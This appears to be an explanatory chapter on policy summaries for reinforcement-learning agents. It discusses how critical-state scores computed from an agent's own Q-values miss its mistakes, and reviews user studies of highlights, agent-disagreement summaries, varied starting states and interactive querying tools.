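Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car that has not learned to recognise pedestrians. Braking is worth 8 and driving on is worth −90, so the true best-to-worst gap is 98. But the car's learned values are 9 for braking and 9.5 for driving on, so it drives on, and the gap between its own values is only 0.5. The empty road in the earlier example scored 1, so the state with the pedestrian ranks below it and never appears in the summary.

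The other scores also miss this state because they are computed from the same learned values. The gap between the best and average action values is 0.25. A softmax policy with a temperature of 1 would have an entropy of 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two actions, so the state also looks unimportant by entropy.

The problem is a general one. The regret of an action is the value of the best action in a state minus the value of the action the agent takes. If Q̂ stands for the learned values and π(s) for the agent's action, the agent's regret by its own values is

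maxₐ Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, π(s)).

For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, the two terms are equal, so the regret is zero in every state, however badly the agent behaves. A policy with some randomness has some regret by its own values, but only because of the randomness. The softmax car brakes 38% of the time, and its average loss at this pedestrian is 0.19 by its own values, while its true average loss is 61.

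A summary can include a mistake if the agent's values for the actions are far apart. Viewers never see mistakes that the agent scores as trivial, and can only infer them from a missing scene, which is weak evidence. Suppose driving has thirty kinds of critical scene and a summary shows ten of them, chosen at random. Summaries of a car that has learned about pedestrians will include a pedestrian scene a third of the time, while summaries of a car that has not will never include one. A viewer who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the car ignores pedestrians should raise this only to about 7% after a summary without such a scene. It is therefore unsurprising that viewers in Huang and colleagues' Pong study did not trust a policy significantly less when its set lacked a critical state.

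A designer can address this by measuring how actions affect the reward in a simulator, as Grushin and colleagues did, instead of relying on the learned values. The measured criticality is negative here, as it was for the car that held its speed behind the braking vehicle, so the designer should look at the most negative scores as well as the highest. This works only if the simulator includes pedestrians and the reward penalises hitting them.

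Another repair is to check the agent's predictions against what happens. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents playing Amidar, an arcade game in which the player collects points along a grid of lines while avoiding enemies. They plotted the error in the agent's value estimates beside the game. This error is the difference between the agent's Q-values and the discounted reward it went on to collect. For the car that predicts 9.5 and gets −90, the error is 99.5. The error can be calculated only after the episode ends, so the warning comes only after a simulated collision. A small error also doesn't prove that the agent behaves well, since a car that crawls along and correctly predicts a poor result has no error.

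They also plotted the distance between the current state and the most similar state from training, using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This can warn people that the agent is in an unfamiliar state. But if the network responds to a pedestrian as it does to an empty road, the distance will be small and the plot won't warn them.

Druce and colleagues tested the display on 18 people, some of whom saw the game without it. Those who had the display gave higher ratings for trust, 3.32 against 2.60 out of 5, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058). They also gave higher ratings for acceptance, 4.02 against 2.67 (p = 0.03), but the four statements behind that rating were all about the interface, not the agent. When asked to predict from paused scenes how the agents would perform, participants with the display did not do significantly better.

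### Small losses that add up

With accurate Q-values, the summary would include the pedestrian, but the gap between the best and worst actions would still not measure the agent's errors. The gap is the expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best, which it may never do. A car that brakes correctly behind every lorry has a wide gap in those states and no regret.

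An exact formula links regret to overall performance. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best possible policy, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and following that policy afterwards. Starting from state s₀, the agent's policy π loses

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))]

compared with the best policy, averaged over runs of π. The inner bracket is the true regret at step t. The formula follows from the fact that Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁). Substituting this turns each bracket into V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁). When these are discounted and added up, the V* terms cancel in pairs, much as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping. Only V*(s₀) minus the discounted total of the rewards is left, and the average of that total is V^π(s₀).

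The total loss therefore depends on both how often the agent makes each mistake and how much it loses each time. The table gives invented numbers for one car, with γ at 0.999, so a loss repeated at every step adds up to about 1,000 times the loss from a single step.

| Situation | How often | True best-to-worst gap | Regret each time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes, and the car slows correctly | 1 step in 500 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
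| Pedestrian whom the car does not recognise | 1 step in 50,000 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Ordinary road, where the car drifts slightly off-centre | 9 steps in 10 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 18 |

A summary scored with the true values would begin with the braking vehicle, where the car loses no reward, and leave out the drifting, which accounts for 90% of the lost reward. A passenger might still prefer to know about the pedestrian, since total lost reward doesn't measure everything a passenger cares about.

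An action's regret can never exceed the true gap between the best and worst actions in that state. So if a viewer has approved the car's action in every state with a true gap above 5, no single mistake elsewhere can reduce the return by more than 5. But with γ at 0.999, mistakes of that size at every step would add up to 5,000.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, including one that loses in this way. In Frogger, the player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs to reach lilypads on the far side. The player has three lives and loses one if the frog is hit, falls in the water or takes more than 100 moves on a level. The table shows how each agent lost its lives in 2,000 test games.

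| Agent | How it differs | Average level reached | Lost in the river | Hit by a car | Out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision frog was so cautious about cars that 70% of its lost lives came from running out of moves, although no single hesitation cost it a life. Its state records only what kind of object it can see in each of four directions, such as a car or a log. Because the state leaves out the number of moves left, the gaps between its Q-values cannot widen as it nears the move limit. A summary of the states with the widest gaps would probably show it avoiding cars, which it does well.

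Small losses like these do show up in averages, such as the average level an agent reaches. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding performance figures to highlights so that viewers can judge the clips against them, but they did not test this with people. Without such figures, a viewer may see a car or a frog behave well in every clip and have no reason to suspect that it scores badly.

### Agents that agree where it matters most

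Separate summaries of two agents can look alike even if the agents act differently in most of the states left out. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir address this with DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that chooses states by comparing the agents' actions.

One agent, the leader, plays the game in a simulator. At every state the algorithm checks what the second agent would do. If the two agents would act differently, the second agent takes over for a fixed number of steps, five in Frogger and ten on a simulated highway, while the algorithm records where it goes. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement and the leader continues. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game come up.

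This produces more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them by where they lead. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The value of a state is the sum of both agents' rescaled values for it, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the states the two agents end up in. Amitai and Amir chose this measure because two agents can each rate the other's action as poor but still arrive at the same place a few steps later, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right.

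Differences in preference can cancel out in this measure because it adds both agents' values for each end state and compares the totals. Suppose a fast car values its own end state at 0.9 and a careful car's at 0.4, while the careful car values them at 0.4 and 0.9. Both states total 1.3, so the disagreement scores zero, even though it shows how the cars differ. If both agents instead value one end state at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 0.6, and the disagreement scores 1.

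In the first user study, 74 people from Mechanical Turk compared three Frogger agents in pairs and chose the better one each time. All the agents played reasonably well, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw a highlight video of each agent, with moments chosen by the gap between the best and second-best actions. The other group saw clips of the two agents disagreeing, with both on screen at once. People who saw disagreements chose correctly more often for every pair (p < 0.0001 for both pairs that included the best agent, and p = 0.018 for the other).

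Many people who saw highlights chose another agent over the best one because one of the best agent's clips showed the frog jumping between logs in a way that looked indecisive. People who saw disagreements could see what the other agent did from the same position. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of states, because only the disagreement group saw the agents side by side.

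The second study had less clear results. In it, 45 people judged which of two highway cars showed more of a given trait. The cars had been trained for different goals, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane. Disagreements gave better answers for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mainly because the highlights of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, highlights did better on one question, though not significantly. People had no clear preference between the methods. The cancelling of tastes may have contributed, since these cars differed in what their rewards favoured, not in skill.

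Comparing actions also gives some protection against the agent's blind spots. If the second car brakes for the pedestrian and the first drives on, the state becomes a candidate even if the first car's gap is small. If both drive on, their actions match, so people aren't shown the state.

Summarising each agent separately can also mislead when agents work as a team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that the most likely sequence of tasks for each agent alone may not match what the agents are most likely to do together. In a study, 20 people answered questions about coordination better with a summary designed for the whole team than with separate diagrams of each agent side by side.

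### States that the recordings never reach

A well-trained agent may take nearly the same route every time, so recordings of it can miss whole parts of a task. In an extreme case, the fear-water frog avoided the water altogether, so it never died in the river and never finished the first level. No clips from its games can show how it would manage a river crossing.

Agents can also depend on details of their training that a viewer would not suspect. Druce and colleagues found that their Amidar agent played much worse when they removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier. The agent seemed to be using the enemies as a signal for how to move, though someone watching the ordinary game might think it was hiding from them until they passed. Their display therefore also showed how well the agent would do after small changes to the current scene, such as moving the player. It marked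 a change in green if the agent would still earn more than 75% of its usual score, and in red otherwise. The study tested the whole display at once, so the effect of these scenarios on their own is unknown.

Frost and colleagues address the problem by changing where the agent begins. They pause it at a random point in a run, let a separate exploring program steer it elsewhere for a fixed number of steps, then return control to the agent and record what it does. Steering the agent, unlike placing it directly in a new state, ensures that it ends up in a situation that is physically reachable.

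In Frost and colleagues' study, people recognised the agent's behaviour in a new room better with these recordings than with runs with critical states, but barely better than by guessing. Whether new starting points help depends on what will be different when people use the agent. The table gives their reasoning about five kinds of change, of which they tested only the first.

| What changes | Are the new recordings likely to help? |
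|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | Yes |
| The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached | No |
| The surroundings change, but the agent's network responds as before | Yes |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | No |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Yes, for what the agent does afterwards |

A road that has turned icy would belong in the fourth row, so footage from dry roads would be of little use even if it had varied starting points. Frost and colleagues also had an unusually good exploring program, which they wrote by hand to cover the grid evenly. This is easy in four small rooms but much harder on a road network.

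*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends critical states when an environment has too many states to show, and exploratory states when the environment will differ from the one used in training. Frost and colleagues suggest combining the two by choosing critical states from the more varied recordings. However, the agent's learned values are likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar states, so a gap score would be a poor way to choose states from those recordings.

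### Viewers fill in the rest

People also judge an agent on behaviour they have not seen. Sequeira and Gervasio used their three frogs to test how these judgements depend on the kind of state a summary shows. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with videos of all three frogs side by side. Most videos contained four clips of about five seconds. Sequeira and Gervasio called the frogs "players" so that participants would think they were watching people.

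Participants rated whether each frog could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far the pattern of ratings across the three frogs differed from their real performance, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

| What the clips showed | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Common states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
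| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| States better than any that could follow | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| States worse than any that could follow | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| States where the frog nearly always did the same thing | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only common states ranked the frogs perfectly on one question and badly on the other, and people who saw only rare states did the reverse. A mixture of the two worked well for both questions. The summary with one clip of each kind was varied but did poorly. Sequeira and Gervasio think this summary confused people, and that showing so many rare or uncertain moments made the frogs look worse than they were. The roughly 42 viewers of each kind of summary all saw the same videos, so different clips might have changed how the summaries compared.

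None of the eleven summaries used a gap score. The closest equivalent showed states where the frog nearly always took the same action, which resembles the low-entropy score. People who saw these states ranked the frogs accurately but did not judge each frog accurately. Sequeira and Gervasio also measured the distance between people's ratings of a frog and its real performance, again from 0 to 1. For the level that the high-vision frog could reach, the distance was 0.91 with these predictable states and 0.48 with the states that were worse than any that could follow. The exact distances depend on how the researchers converted ratings and game levels to a common scale, but the result is consistent with the fact that a viewer who sees a frog only where its behaviour is settled has little evidence of how it copes elsewhere. People's confidence hardly varied between the summaries, although their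 accuracy did.

The researchers' measure had a similar gap. They asked viewers where each frog needed practice and compared the answers with the number of lives it lost in each part of the game. The fear-water frog lost none in the river, so a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have counted as wrong.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest telling viewers what kind of moment each clip shows, so that they do not mistake a rare failure for normal play. Labelling each clip with the state's frequency would tell them more. The Frogger study supports choosing clips partly by frequency, but its viewers did not see the frequencies, so it does not show whether people would use such labels correctly.

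A summary could also take account of what viewers already think. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticises both 2018 scores for ignoring this. It proposes choosing demonstrations that bring the viewer's current belief about the agent's reward closer to the agent's actual behaviour. If a viewer assumes that every car stops for pedestrians, for example, that is a reason to show one that does not. The designer still needs to know that the car drives on and to estimate reasonably well what the viewer believes.

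### Scoring states with someone else's values

If a designer can obtain Q-values from a better driver, either a stronger program or a model of a human driver, the critical states no longer have to be chosen using the agent's own Q-values. If the better driver's values are 8 and −90, the state with the pedestrian has a gap of 98 and goes to the top of the list. The designer can also calculate the regret of the agent's choice, and so show mistakes instead of only important moments.

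The formula for total loss still holds if another policy replaces the best one. The bracketed terms then add up to the difference in performance between the two policies, and some may be negative in states where the agent does better than the other policy. A designer could use this to find the states that account for most of the difference in performance between a new version of a car's software and the previous one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) takes a related approach, explaining an agent by comparing it with a baseline policy at decision points chosen from a large pool of states.

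Comparing the agent with another policy can reveal these failures only if the other policy has learned what the agent has not. Two cars trained on the same roads with the same rewards will probably both overlook the same pedestrian. A person's judgement is more independent, which is why Brown and colleagues' driver's test used the tester's own values, but they tried it mainly on simulated agents. DISAGREEMENTS gives only partial evidence that viewers benefit from a second opinion, because it ranks the clips using both agents' values.

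### Letting viewers ask

Viewers can also choose the states themselves. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a program that lets people set up a situation on screen, for example by moving a robot or removing an obstacle, and see what the robot would do. With a similar program, a viewer who wonders about pedestrians could put one in the road, even if that state has a low score or the car has never encountered a pedestrian.

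One study compared three ways of learning about a simulated robot from 25 examples. In the first, a teaching algorithm picked all the examples. In the second, people asked for all of them, and in the third, the algorithm picked some and people asked for the rest. Each of the 24 participants learned about three robots, using a different method for each, and then predicted the robots' actions in 20 situations. One robot carried out rescue tasks, one navigated a room, and one sorted recycling.

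People scored higher with the mixed method than with the algorithm alone for all three robots, and the largest difference was for the recycling robot (90% against 68%). Across the whole study, though, the method had no significant effect on understanding (p = 0.17 for predicting actions and p = 0.22 for ranking the robots' goals). People who chose every example themselves did about as well as those who used the mixed method. Qian and Unhelkar think that people often know what they are unsure about better than an algorithm can guess. 92% of participants rated the examples they asked for as important to their learning.

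None of the three methods used critical states, so the study does not show how critical states would compare with questions when real people are learning. The first method used the algorithm that Huang, Held and colleagues developed in 2017 for teaching a robot's objective. Qian and Unhelkar chose it because it had done better with simulated learners than the best-to-worst gap and random selection.

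*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) includes a direct comparison with highlights for a different kind of question. Its tool lets viewers search a library of recorded clips using drop-down menus. On a simulated highway, a viewer can ask for clips that begin with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end in lane 4. The program turns the request into a logical formula and finds matching stretches of the recordings. The menus in the study allowed 30,000 different requests.

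The first user study tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. The researchers analysed data from 38 of the 40 participants. These 38 matched requests to clips and descriptions better than chance on all six questions, with about 90% correct on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring conditions on what happens in the middle of a clip. In the second study, people with some knowledge of AI tried to find the fault in a driving agent, and they did better with the search tool than with highlights. Amitai and colleagues also observed them forming, testing and rejecting explanations for the fault, which a fixed video does not allow.

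Unlike Qian and Unhelkar's program, a search tool can find only what happened in the recordings, and it needs an expert to decide beforehand what the menus will contain. If the menus have no entry for pedestrians, users cannot search for them. In the first study, participants said they most wanted to see the car respond to obstacles in the road, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, but they could not make most of these requests through the menus.
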